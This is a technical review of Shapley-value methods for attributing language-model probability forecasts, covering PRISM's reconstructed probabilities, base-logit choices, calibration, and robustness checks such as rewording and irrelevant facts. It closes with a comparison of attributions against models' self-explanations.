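Tests of this method covered eight data sets with 40 evaluations per factor, which would be 400 for ten factors. With decision trees as the simple model, the average squared error was 11 times lower than with random orders and 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. Relative to the overall size of the contributions, the typical error was about 1%, compared with 4% for random orders. With few evaluations, however, the decision trees were less accurate than KernelSHAP. The tests also explained only neural networks and random forests, which give the same output every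 time. If a language model's answers vary by 0.2 or 0.3 in log-odds, that noise could easily outweigh the improvement.

KernelSHAP can also use fewer subsets. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley values, cites experiments in which an improved version matched the accuracy of the standard one with 5% to 50% of the subsets. The improved version pairs each subset with its complement, the factors it leaves out, and corrects the weights in the regression. In an example with ten factors, Mayer and Wüthrich found that KernelSHAP with such pairs was more efficient per evaluation than random orders with their reverses. An order and its reverse gave more accurate contributions than one pair of subsets but required ten times as many evaluations.

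Other methods are for much longer inputs. *SPEX* (2025) uses a Fourier transform to find a small number of strong interactions among many features, and can derive Shapley values from them. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX works with around 1,000 features. ProxySPEX itself needs fewer model outputs because it first fits decision trees to them. Witter and colleagues cite results in which ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to five evaluations per feature, which is 60 prompts for a dozen facts, and less accurate with more.

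A user with a dozen facts has little need for methods built for 1,000 features. Querying all 4,096 subsets may be practical if the prompts are short. Otherwise, the user can sample 20 random orders and their reverses, which takes at most 442 answers. If the user stores and reuses those answers, the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the estimate with all the facts and the estimate with none.

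## Adding the contributions back into a probability

PRISM has a second step that most Shapley methods lack. Nan and colleagues add the contributions to a base logit and convert the sum into a new estimate, the *reconstructed probability*:

reconstructed probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(base logit + sum of contributions))

If additivity held exactly, adding the contributions back would only return the model's own answer to the full set of facts. The reconstructed probability can differ from that answer only because PRISM's sampled, paired ratings need not add up to it and its base logit may come from another source. These differences could make the forecast better or worse, so the method needs testing against real outcomes.

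### One patient, three base logits

In the paper's first stroke example, an 82-year-old woman smokes and has hypertension and heart disease. Hypertension contributes 1.64, age 1.17, smoking 0.85, heart disease 0.66 and being female −0.08, while the other five factors contribute nothing, for a total of 4.24. Nan and colleagues start from a base probability of 1%, which has log-odds of −4.595. Adding the total gives log-odds of −0.355, which is a probability of 41%.

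However, the paper's appendix lists the base as 0.1%, the model's direct estimate for the reference instance. With that base, the same contributions give log-odds of −2.67, or a probability of 6.5%. The two bases agree for the other three data sets, so one of the stroke figures is probably a mistake. Nan and colleagues also suggest using the population average as the base. In the stroke data, that average is 4.87%, which would raise the woman's estimate to 78%.

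| Patient | Sum of contributions | Base 0.1% | Base 1% | Base 4.87% | Had a stroke? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| woman, 82 | 4.24 | 6.5% | 41% | 78% | yes |
| man, 68 | 4.07 | 5.5% | 37% | 75% | yes |
| woman, 52 | 2.49 | 1.2% | 11% | 38% | no |
| woman, 29 | 0.21 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.9% | no |

The population average is the hardest of the three to justify here. The contributions are measured from the low-risk reference instance, so adding them to the average counts some of the risk twice.

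The natural base is the model's own estimate for the reference instance, 0.1%. However, the model gave that probability directly, while the contributions come from ratings between 1 and 10. If a rating of 1 means 10%, a base on the same scale must be at least 10%, and a base of 10% would give the 82-year-old an estimate of 89%.

### Why the base doesn't change the ranking

The four patients rank in the same order under all three bases, because each base adds the same constant to every patient's sum, and converting log-odds to a probability preserves the order.

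Nan and colleagues' main accuracy measures depend only on this order. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The estimates for the four patients in the table would score 1 with any of the bases, even though the 0.1% base gives neither stroke patient a risk above 7%. AUPRC summarizes how many of the highest-ranked patients had a stroke. F1 measures accuracy at one cutoff, which Nan and colleagues choose after seeing the results, so the cutoff moves with the base.

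A high score on these measures therefore doesn't show that 41% is a better estimate than 6.5%. A doctor who treats patients with estimates above 20% would treat the 82-year-old at 41% but not at 6.5%.

The ranking is reliable only when all cases share the same base probability. If football matches and apple varieties have different base probabilities, using a common one would change their order.

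### Results on four data sets

The main experiment covers income above $50,000, heart disease, stroke and loan default. For each, Nan and colleagues drew 300 test cases, half of them positive, and used GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro. They compared PRISM with ten baselines:

- a probability stated once, or averaged over five or ten answers
- a phrase such as "somewhat likely", chosen once or by a vote among five or ten answers
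- a prompt that includes 10 or 20 solved examples
- a pair of opposite questions ("will" and "will not"), with the answers combined
- BIRD, which combines separate judgments about factors in a Bayesian model

The table compares PRISM's AUROC with that of the best baseline in each case.

| Data set | Model | PRISM | Best baseline | Difference | Standard error of PRISM's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
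| Adult Census (income) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.851 | 0.819 | +0.032 | 0.022 |
| Heart disease | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.816 | 0.807 | +0.009 | 0.025 |
| Stroke | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.814 | 0.816 | −0.002 | 0.031 |
| Lending | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.655 | 0.636 | +0.019 | 0.031 |
| Adult Census (income) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.876 | 0.864 | +0.012 | 0.020 |
| Heart disease | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.844 | 0.834 | +0.010 | 0.022 |
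| Stroke | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.826 | 0.836 | −0.010 | 0.025 |
| Lending | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.654 | 0.626 | +0.028 | 0.031 |

PRISM beats the best of ten baselines in six of eight comparisons, and its average lead over all eight is about 0.01. Only one difference is larger than the standard error of PRISM's own score. Picking the best baseline after the fact somewhat favors the baselines. All the methods rate the same cases, so the differences may be less noisy than the separate scores, but the paper reports no test of the differences.

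PRISM also uses 200 ratings for a stroke patient, compared with at most ten answers for the direct baselines. More direct answers might not have helped much, though. On Adult Census with GPT-4.1-mini, averaging five answers instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.819, but averaging ten gave 0.816.

It is unclear which part of PRISM produces the gains. Its ratings use a different scale from the direct answers, and the model sees 20 records side by side. Adding many contributions also separates records more finely than direct answers, in which the model keeps writing the same few numbers, and breaking ties can by itself improve a ranking. A useful control would be to have the model rate each full record directly in the same kind of table, without the Shapley step.

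PRISM's advantage over BIRD is clearer. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the model propose relevant factors and give coarse probabilities. PRISM's AUROC is higher than that of Nan and colleagues' version of BIRD in all eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.10. BIRD is the only baseline whose structure a user can inspect, so PRISM looks like a good choice for someone who needs an inspectable calculation, even if it is no more accurate than averaging direct answers.

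### Hospital readmissions and wines

Nan and colleagues tested PRISM on predicting hospital readmission within 30 days. They used 200 discharge summaries, half from patients who were readmitted, and divided each into eight factors. Their table shows mixed results, although they write that PRISM achieves "consistently higher performance".

| Measure | Model | PRISM | Best direct baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
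| AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.630 | 0.641 |
| AUROC | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.659 | 0.672 |
| AUPRC | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.645 | 0.627 |
| AUPRC | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.673 | 0.675 |
| F1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.688 | 0.657 |
| F1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.674 | 0.667 |

AUROC is lower for both models. With 200 cases, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, so these differences don't show that PRISM is worse either.

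PRISM's largest gain is on a wine data set, where the task is to identify which of three grape varieties a wine comes from. PRISM calculates a separate set of contributions for each variety. It was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 43.7% for one direct answer and 45.3% for a vote among ten. Nan and colleagues credit the paired comparisons, since direct prompting seems to confuse Grignolino with Barbera, which have similar measurements. That is plausible, but some of the gain could come from collecting probabilities for all three varieties, since the direct prompt was only for the most likely one.

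### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Unlike the ranking, calibration depends on the base.

The balanced test sets complicate this check, because half of the test patients had a stroke but only 4.87% of those in the full data set did. Nan and colleagues correct for this by weighting each stroke patient by 0.097 and each other patient by 1.90, which restores the 4.87% rate. They then group patients with similar estimates and compare the average estimate in each group with the weighted share who had a stroke.

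The weights make the results for high-risk patients very uncertain. For an estimate of 41% to be calibrated, about 93% of the test patients with that estimate must have had a stroke. In a group of 30 patients, 28 strokes give a weighted rate of 42%, but 27 give only 32%.

Nan and colleagues report that PRISM's estimates stay close to the actual rates on all four data sets, and closer than the baselines on stroke and loans. They also report that the actual rate always rises with PRISM's estimate, but sometimes falls as a baseline's estimate rises. They present these results as curves and do not discuss numerical calibration errors.

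They add that good calibration requires "a proper base logit". The stroke curve is hard to interpret because there are two stroke bases, 0.1% and 1%. Moving from the first to the second multiplies every patient's odds by about ten, so at most one version can be well calibrated. Changing the base cannot fix contributions that are generally too large or too small. A user who knows the real stroke rate could also shift the direct answers by a constant, so a fair comparison would give both methods that information.

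### Apple prices and football matches

In one of two small studies that use text, GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that the price of each apple variety would rise in 2025. In the worked examples, PRISM gave 51% for Honeycrisp, whose price rose the most, and 9% for Granny Smith, whose price fell the most. Direct prompting with the same summaries also rated Honeycrisp highest, though its answers varied widely between runs. Only PRISM rated Granny Smith below the other varieties. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are hard to compare on the varieties in between.

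GPT-5-mini estimated the chance of a home win in ten English football matches. PRISM gave a home win a low probability in the three matches the home team lost, 50% to 60% in the two draws, and more than 70% in two of the five home wins. Ten matches are too few to tell which method forecasts better, but one of them shows how a reconstructed probability can differ from a direct answer.

Manchester City played Tottenham at home in August 2025. Asked directly, the model gave City a 65% chance of winning. PRISM gave 44%, with these contributions:

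| Factor | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| squad quality | +0.47 |
| recent form | +0.15 |
| external conditions | 0.00 |
| past matches between the teams | −0.41 |
| injuries and fitness | −0.45 |
| total | −0.24 |

The total of −0.24 gives 44% only if the base logit is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. Nan and colleagues use this base when they have no prior knowledge of an event. The contributions fully explain the move from 50% to 44%, but they cannot explain the model's direct answer of 65%. That answer has log-odds of +0.62, so the facts would need to add 0.62 to the base, and instead they subtract 0.24. Presenting the table as the reasons for the model's 65% estimate would therefore get the overall direction wrong.

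The base could account for the whole gap. With a base of 70%, the same contributions would give 65%. A base that high is quite possible because the prompt names both teams and the home side even when it contains none of the five factors. Without those factors, the model's estimate probably still favors City, which is usually the stronger team. That advantage cancels when PRISM subtracts the paired ratings, and a base of 50% doesn't restore it.

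City lost, and Nan and colleagues say the result "aligns more closely" with PRISM's estimate. They suggest that direct prompting relies on general impressions and favors strong teams. But a team with a 65% chance of winning still fails to win about one time in three, so a single defeat is weak evidence. Other pre-match forecasts were close to the direct answer. City won 61.7% of 10,000 simulations by the data company Opta (beIN SPORTS, 2025), and betting odds implied a 67.1% chance before adjusting for the bookmaker's margin (FOX Sports, 2025).

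### The case for the reconstructed forecast

The main argument for trusting the reconstruction over a single answer is that it combines many small judgments, whose errors average out if they are partly independent. Making the judgments separately could also stop one striking fact or a general impression from dominating the forecast.

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro are now old models, and there seems to be no published replication of PRISM on newer ones. The closest test is *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose five models include GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. LEAP shows the model one piece of evidence at a time and has it rate how strongly that evidence supports each possible answer. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine these ratings with a starting estimate (a prior). Like PRISM, it replaces the model's overall judgment with a calculation, but it doesn't use Shapley values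 or background sets.

Given the same evidence, LEAP picked the right answer more often than direct forecasting for all five models. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was lower (better) for three of the five. On a smaller set of questions, Chen and colleagues controlled for LEAP's prior and its extra computation.

| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score |
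| --- | --- | --- |
| one direct forecast | 5,733 | 0.269 |
| average of two direct forecasts that use LEAP's prior | 11,753 | 0.250 |
| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 |

This is better evidence for combining separate judgments than anything in the PRISM paper, because neither the prior nor the number of tokens explains the gain. The prior is still essential, since without it LEAP's Brier score was 0.281, worse than that of one direct forecast. This is a reason to doubt PRISM's practice of starting every match and apple variety at 50%.

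*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a separate base probability, which it calculates with a statistical model where possible, such as a model of stock returns. The language model then sets a multiplier on the odds for each factor that the statistical model leaves out. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123. Some of that gain may come from better data, because the system searches for data differently from the direct forecaster it was compared with. The multipliers improved on the base probability alone in every setting.

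Two studies use older or smaller models. One of them, *ANCHOR* (2026), tested Qwen2.5-72B on judging which of two conditions better supports an outcome. Its F1 score against human judgments was 0.606 when a Bayesian model combined Qwen's assessments of separate factors, and 0.470 when Qwen stated probabilities directly.

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a log-odds formula to Qwen-3-32B's answers about up to 256 combinations of factors. Across five data sets, the formula made the right decision 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the model's direct answers. Without the terms for interactions between factors, the formula's accuracy fell to 71.0%, so adding fixed weights was less accurate than asking the model directly.

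PRISM is less exposed to this problem because it calculates new contributions for each case. In its loan experiment, an income above $120,000 had an average contribution of −0.65 for applicants who wanted more than $30,000, but only −0.26 for those who wanted less than $10,000.

### The case for treating the gap as a warning

Better forecasts do not help explain why the model gave its direct answer. The gap between the direct answer and the reconstruction is the part of the direct answer that the attribution does not explain. In the City match, this gap is 0.86 in log-odds, larger than any of the five contributions. A gap can mean that the base is wrong, that the summaries left something out or that the paired ratings follow a different pattern from the direct answer, and none of these makes the reconstruction more accurate.

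The direct answer may also combine the facts better than the calculation does. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this with problems that have an exact answer. They gave models six reports about an unknown yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how much reports from the same source depended on each other. They compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when told to count only the first report from each source.

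When the reports were independent, this rule discarded useful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Following the rule exactly gives an error of 0.044, so their answers without it must have been almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule less closely, and the instruction reduced its error by 0.014.

PRISM doesn't impose this rule, and facts about patients or football teams rarely come with stated reliabilities. Still, splitting up and recombining judgments may improve the strongest models' estimates less than those of the models Nan and colleagues tested. A user who has past cases with known outcomes can check this by scoring both the direct and the reconstructed estimates. Without such cases, publishing the direct answer and the base next to the reconstructed probability at least shows readers how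 far the two estimates differ.

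## Testing whether an attribution holds up

Contributions can add up exactly even if they depend on one wording of the prompt or on chance results from a single run. The user can check for this with five tests, listed roughly in order of effort.

| Test | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- |
| repeat the run with fresh answers | contributions change sign or rank |
| add an irrelevant fact | it gets as much credit as the facts of interest |
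| reword the question | contributions change sign or rank |
| compare each contribution with the factor's effect alone and when left out | the three numbers are far apart or have different signs |
| remove the top factors | the probability barely moves, or moves the wrong way |

Much of the evidence comes from Mohammadi's audit of simulated choices. He tested four open-weight models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B) on choices between two flights, two hotels or two smartphones. Each category has sixteen questions, covering every combination of two prices and two levels of one other attribute, such as travel time. He read exact token probabilities, so the changes described below do not come from random sampling of answers.

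His main example is a choice between Flight A, which costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and Flight B, which costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The audit's tests also apply to probability estimates based on whole facts, but the effects may differ in size there because the audit concerns choices and mostly divides credit among words.

### Repeating the run

The user repeats the whole procedure with fresh answers. If the background sets were a sample, the user also draws new sets. Reusing stored answers, as Naudot and colleagues do to restore additivity, would hide the variation that this test should measure.

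*Shapley in Context* (2026) describes such a test for attributions of financial risk. It compares each factor's rank in a single run with its rank when the contributions are averaged over runs. The ranks were very stable when the average contributions were far apart, but factors with close averages sometimes swapped places. Two factors that swap places between runs are better reported as tied.

Repeating a question cannot show whether a model's answer depends on the wording because, as Mohammadi points out, asking an unchanged question again only draws more answers from the same distribution. A model that always answers 30% to one wording and 20% to another would pass a repetition test.

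Passing on one model is also weak evidence that an attribution holds for another. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven models yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. They measured agreement between models by r², which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.72 for the log-odds of the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Even Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had an r² of 0.96 on answers, reached only 0.83 on deletions. An attribution therefore needs to be recomputed after a model update, even if the answers have hardly changed.

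### Adding an irrelevant fact

Next, the user adds a factor that should not matter, such as the patient's eye color, and uses its contribution as a rough yardstick for the others. If eye color gets 0.2, a score of 0.2 for a medical fact may not mean much. Several irrelevant facts make a better yardstick than one, since a single fact might happen to have no effect.

The result can depend on the instructions. When Panda and colleagues tested psychiatric risk scores under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores drifted as irrelevant facts accumulated. They did not drift reliably when the instruction asked for formal logic or emphasized the human impact. This test should therefore use the same prompt as the attribution.

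Mohammadi also inserted four zero-width spaces, which are invisible, after the flight question. Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, then fell to 0.500 when he added a fifth space.

This is possible because a language model processes pieces of text as numerical codes, and an invisible character has a code like any other. The preferred answer changed because the model's probability was already close to 50%. The shift in log-odds was 0.375, from −0.25 to 0.125, which is still about as large as the largest contribution of any price or travel time in the same question.

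Layout can matter more. Five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. For Gemma 4 31B, that probability never rose above 0.001 with any number of blank lines, but its log-odds varied by up to 5.19. Someone who attributes log-odds should therefore check stability in log-odds too.

### Rewording the question

One test is to repeat the attribution with several equivalent versions of the question, including some that list the facts in a different order. Mohammadi advises writing these versions down before seeing any answers. Otherwise, a researcher could choose the wording that gives the result they want, a practice he calls "prompt hacking".

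He made ten small edits to the flight question, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. He treated these edits and a $150 change in the price of Flight A as eleven separate factors. Eleven factors have 2,048 combinations, so he could calculate the contributions exactly.

For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together got more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change got more credit than the ten edits together on three quarters of the questions.

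These comparisons weigh ten edits against one price change and ignore signs, so they can overstate the effect of rewording. In the main example, the absolute values of the ten edits' contributions for Muse Glimmer add up to 1.16, but the signed contributions add up to only 0.50. Making all ten edits thus raises the probability of Flight A from 44% to about 56%. Raising Flight A's price by $150 has a much larger effect, −3.25 in log-odds with the original wording and −2.50 with all ten edits.

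Wording can still change a study's conclusions. Mohammadi used the answers to the sixteen flight questions to estimate how much Muse Glimmer would pay to save an hour of travel. The estimate ranged from $47 to $86 across the 1,024 combinations of the ten edits.

He also tested a common sales phrase by writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200". Adding "only" to the original question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. He then added "only" to each of the 1,024 versions of the question.

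| Effect of "only" on the cheaper flight's probability | Number of wordings |
| --- | --- |
| raised it | 347 |
| lowered it | 429 |
| left it unchanged | 248 |

The average effect was close to zero, at −0.01 in log-odds. This can happen because the effect of "only" depends on the words around it. For example, adding "only" changes nothing when the question says "is priced at" instead of "costs". The audit does not explain why the model responds this way. Small effects may have gone undetected in some of the 248 unchanged cases, because Muse Glimmer's log-odds mostly move in steps of 1/16.

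A consistent effect may still be unintended. For the same question, "only" lowered the cheaper flight's probability in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings for Gemma 4 31B and in 994 for Gemma 4 12B.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found a similar dependence using a different method, a mathematical approximation of how models respond to small changes in a prompt. The template around a question contributed more to the model's logits than the question itself.

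Instructions may not remove this dependence on order. *Robustness is Important* (2025) describes a test in which models predicted numbers from examples in the prompt. Reordering the examples still changed the predictions when the prompt said they were in no particular order, and in one setting it changed them more than it did without that statement.

### Comparing contributions with alone and left-out effects

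A factor's *alone effect* is the change in log-odds when it is the only factor present. Its *left-out effect* is the drop in log-odds when only that factor is removed from the full set. An exact Shapley calculation already includes the answers needed for both effects. With sampling, computing both takes at most two extra answers per factor.

If the factors do not interact, the alone effect, the left-out effect and the contribution are all equal. In the stroke example, age has an alone effect of 1.69, a contribution of 1.53 and a left-out effect of 1.35, so the contribution is a reasonable summary. The flight question is very different, as the table of Mohammadi's results for Muse Glimmer shows. Positive numbers favor Flight A.

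| Piece of the prompt | Contribution | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." at the end of the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

The two prices and two travel times have only 11.2% of the total credit, ignoring signs, and the other 45 pieces of the prompt have the rest. But removing any one of these four pieces changes the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31.

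The numbers differ because they are computed from different prompts. The left-out effect compares the complete question with one that lacks a single value. The contribution averages over many prompts in which, on average, underscores replace half of the other pieces. "$200" is of little use to the model if the prompt does not show which flight costs $200 or what the other flight costs. Each value also gets only a share of any effect it produces jointly with other words.

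The 11.2% figure does not mean that Muse Glimmer ignores prices and travel times. In ten of the sixteen flight questions, one flight is better on at least one attribute and no worse on the other. All four models chose the better flight in all ten, with a probability above 0.9 each time.

A persona (a description of the person the model should imitate) can have a large effect but receive very little credit. When Mohammadi placed the sentence "You are a consumer" before the flight question, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562, a drop of 2.1 in log-odds, but the sentence received only about 1% of the credit.

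One reason is that the sentence changed how the model responded to the rest of the prompt. Within the question, the share of the credit that went to the prices and travel times rose from 21% to 34%. When the persona has an effect by interacting with other words, those words share the credit.

The two results also have different starting points. The probability of 0.915 is for a prompt with no persona message, but the Shapley calculation represents an absent persona as a row of underscores. The sentence's Shapley value therefore excludes any effect that a persona message would have regardless of its content. Comparing the answers with and without the persona message shows how much it changes the answer.

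Contributions seem more reliable when the prompts remain readable. For the three models with precise scores, contributions typically had the same sign as the left-out effect for 76% to 89% of the edits to the flight questions, compared with 66% to 74% of single words surrounded by underscores. Whole facts about a patient may behave more like the edits, but the audit did not test this.

### Contributions near zero

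A contribution near zero can mean that a factor has almost no effect, or that it has opposite effects that cancel. Suppose a prompt can include either or both of two facts about a patient, "takes blood thinners" and "has an irregular heartbeat". Mentioning blood thinners alone might raise the estimated risk of a stroke by 1 in log-odds, because the drug suggests a heart problem. If the prompt already mentions the irregular heartbeat, adding blood thinners might lower the estimate by 1, because the drug protects against strokes. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so the contribution of "takes blood thinners" is zero.

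Mohammadi found that one of his ten edits, putting both flights on one line, raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. The edit's contribution was −0.08.

Alone and left-out effects help to distinguish these cases.

| Contribution | Alone effect | Left-out effect | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
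| near zero | near zero | near zero | the factor has little effect |
| near zero | positive | negative | opposite effects cancel |
| positive | positive | near zero | other factors give the same information |
| small | near zero | large | the factor matters mainly in combination with others |

The first row is not conclusive. With three factors, the first could raise the log-odds by 1 when only the second is present, lower them by 1 when only the third is present, and otherwise change nothing, in which case all three numbers would be zero. The user can detect this by looking at the range of the first factor's logit differences, which the Shapley calculation has already produced.

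### Do contributions depend on the other factors?

If the model takes combinations of facts into account, a fact's contribution should vary from case to case. Nan and colleagues checked this for PRISM by grouping loan applicants by income and loan amount. Requesting more than $30,000 added an average of 0.18 to the log-odds of default for applicants who earned more than $120,000, and more for those who earned less. High income also lowered the estimated risk more when the loan was large.

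This is evidence that PRISM's contributions vary with the other facts, and in a sensible direction. The check does not use actual defaults, so it does not show that the model gets the size of the interaction right. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as credit score or interest rate.

PRISM's 1-to-10 scale could also explain part of the pattern. A high earner who wants a small loan may already score near 1 before income is counted, which leaves high income little room to lower the score. The same fact could then get different contributions in different cases, even if the model's underlying judgment just added up the effects of each fact. Repeating the check with percentages instead of scores would test this.

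### Removing the top factors

The user can also use the contributions to predict how the answer should change when several factors are removed. In the stroke example, age and hypertension have contributions of 1.53 and 1.02, so removing both should lower the log-odds from −0.85 to −3.40, a probability of 3.2%. This is close to the model's answer of 4% for smoking alone. The prediction is much less accurate for "$200" in the flight question, where the contribution implies a fall of 0.19 but the actual fall is 1.88.

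Removing each factor on its own can miss overlapping facts. It is better to remove the top factors one after another, without putting any back, and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP this way on data about income and heart disease, using a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They removed up to ten table fields per case, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer after each removal. They report that this probability fell faster than when they removed fields at random or in order of importance to XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. They present the results as curves, without numerical measures of the differences.

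Neither comparison is a very hard test of TabSHAP, because its ranking comes from the language model's own responses to missing fields, whereas the XGBoost ranking describes a different model. A harder test would be to compare it with a ranking of fields by how much the language model's answer changes when each one is left out, which takes only one extra answer per field.

The test also covers only the ranking, because TabSHAP's scores do not show whether a field raises or lowers the probability. Its value function measures how similar the model's answer for a subset S is to its answer for the full record:

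v(S) = 1 − JSD(P(all), P(S)) / ln 2

P(all) and P(S) are the model's probabilities for the possible answers, given the full record and given only the subset S. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2 when they have no overlap. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of heart disease for the full record. If it gives 30% for one subset and 70% for another, both subsets have a value of about 0.97, although their answers differ from the full answer in opposite directions.

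A field's score is the average value of the sampled subsets that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. This is closer to a Banzhaf value than to a Shapley value, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe it as an approximation.

They then subtract the lowest score from all the scores and rescale the results to add up to 1, so the lowest-ranked field always gets zero, even if it matters. For example, raw scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 become 0, 0.17 and 0.83. Such scores can help someone decide which fields to inspect first, but they cannot predict how far or in which direction the probability will move.

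### What to publish with an attribution

Mohammadi recommends that researchers report Shapley values with their factors, reference, scale and uncertainty, alongside the effects of single changes. Readers need these details to interpret or repeat the attribution of a probability estimate.

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| factors | the exact text of each factor, how the user chose it and what stayed fixed in every prompt |
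| absence rule | whether absent facts were deleted, masked or replaced, with the full reference instance if there was one |
| scale | log-odds or probability, the limits used for 0 and 1, and how any ratings became probabilities |
| prompt and model | the complete prompt with any persona, answer format and order of facts, plus the model version, its settings and whether it reasoned first |
| sampling | the number of background sets, how the user drew them, and whether answers were stored or requested again, since fresh answers can break additivity |
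| uncertainty | separate figures for the choice of background sets, repeated answers and equivalent wordings |
| checks | each factor's alone and left-out effects, the contributions of any irrelevant facts and the result of removing the top factors |

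## Comparing attributions with the model's own explanations

A user who has calculated contributions can also ask the model which facts mattered and compare the two accounts. For the stroke patient, the user would:

1. Calculate the contributions from the model's answers.
2. Ask the model which facts affected its estimate, in which direction and in what order of importance. The reply is the model's *self-explanation*.
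3. Measure how well the reply agrees with the contributions.

Asking a model whether each feature raised or lowered its estimate, and how the features rank, makes more sense than asking for exact scores. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models scored the features they had used to decide whether two records described the same thing. Several replies described the scores as "illustrative placeholders".

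### Measures of agreement

Suppose the model's explanation lists all three facts as raising the risk of a stroke, with hypertension ranked first, age second and smoking third. The contributions are also positive for all three facts, but age ranks ahead of hypertension. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.5. Kendall's τ has the same range and compares the facts in pairs. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

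| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agreement in sign | the direction of each fact's effect | the size of the effect |
| rank correlation | the order of importance | whether the gaps between facts are large or tiny |
| correlation between contributions and feature values | the stated direction with the trend across many cases | the size of the effect, and effects that change direction |
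| correlation between influence and mention | whether the model mentions the facts that changed its answer, and only those | the direction and size of the effect |

The third measure checks, for example, whether the contribution of age rises with age across many patients. It can fail for a feature like body mass index. If very low and very high values both raise the estimate, the correlation between body mass index and its contribution may be close to zero even though the feature matters.

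The fourth measure comes from tests that insert a word or phrase into a prompt and check whether the answer changes. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that some earlier tests looked only at insertions that changed the answer. A model could pass those tests by mentioning every insertion in its explanation, but it would get no credit under the correlation.

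A model could score well on any of these measures by using general knowledge, such as that smoking raises the risk of stroke, rather than information about how it produces its own estimates. A useful control is to have a different model guess whether each factor raises or lowers the first model's estimate.

### Two studies of financial predictions

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (October 2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues compared Shapley attributions with the models' own explanations for loans from the lending platform LendingClub. They gave 21 features of each loan to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, without any solved examples, and asked for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation.

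The researchers attributed the stated probabilities, not their log-odds, for 250 loans. They grouped loans into five clusters and took the center of each as a typical record. To fill in absent features, they inserted values from each record in turn and averaged the model's five answers. With four random feature orders, each loan required about 440 model calls.

They then named each feature in a separate prompt and asked whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They discuss the replies for two features. For the loan's sub-grade, a credit rating from A1 to G5, all three models' replies matched their contributions. All three said a borrower's debt-to-income ratio had a negative effect, but Gemma's contributions were positive at high ratios.

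The December study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), covered more features. It used four models and three data sets:

- 7,027 Polish companies, of which 3.9% went bankrupt within a year (20 features)
- 79,206 loans, of which 80.3% were repaid (12 numerical features in the comparison)
- 23,001 employees with Hong Kong financial licenses, of which 2.1% lapsed within a month (15 features)

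This time the models output only a probability, and the researchers handled absent features the same way as before. For each feature, they correlated its contributions with its values, counting a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative and anything between as neutral. They compared the result with the model's own label of "positive", "negative" or "neutral", which they requested both with and without a reason.

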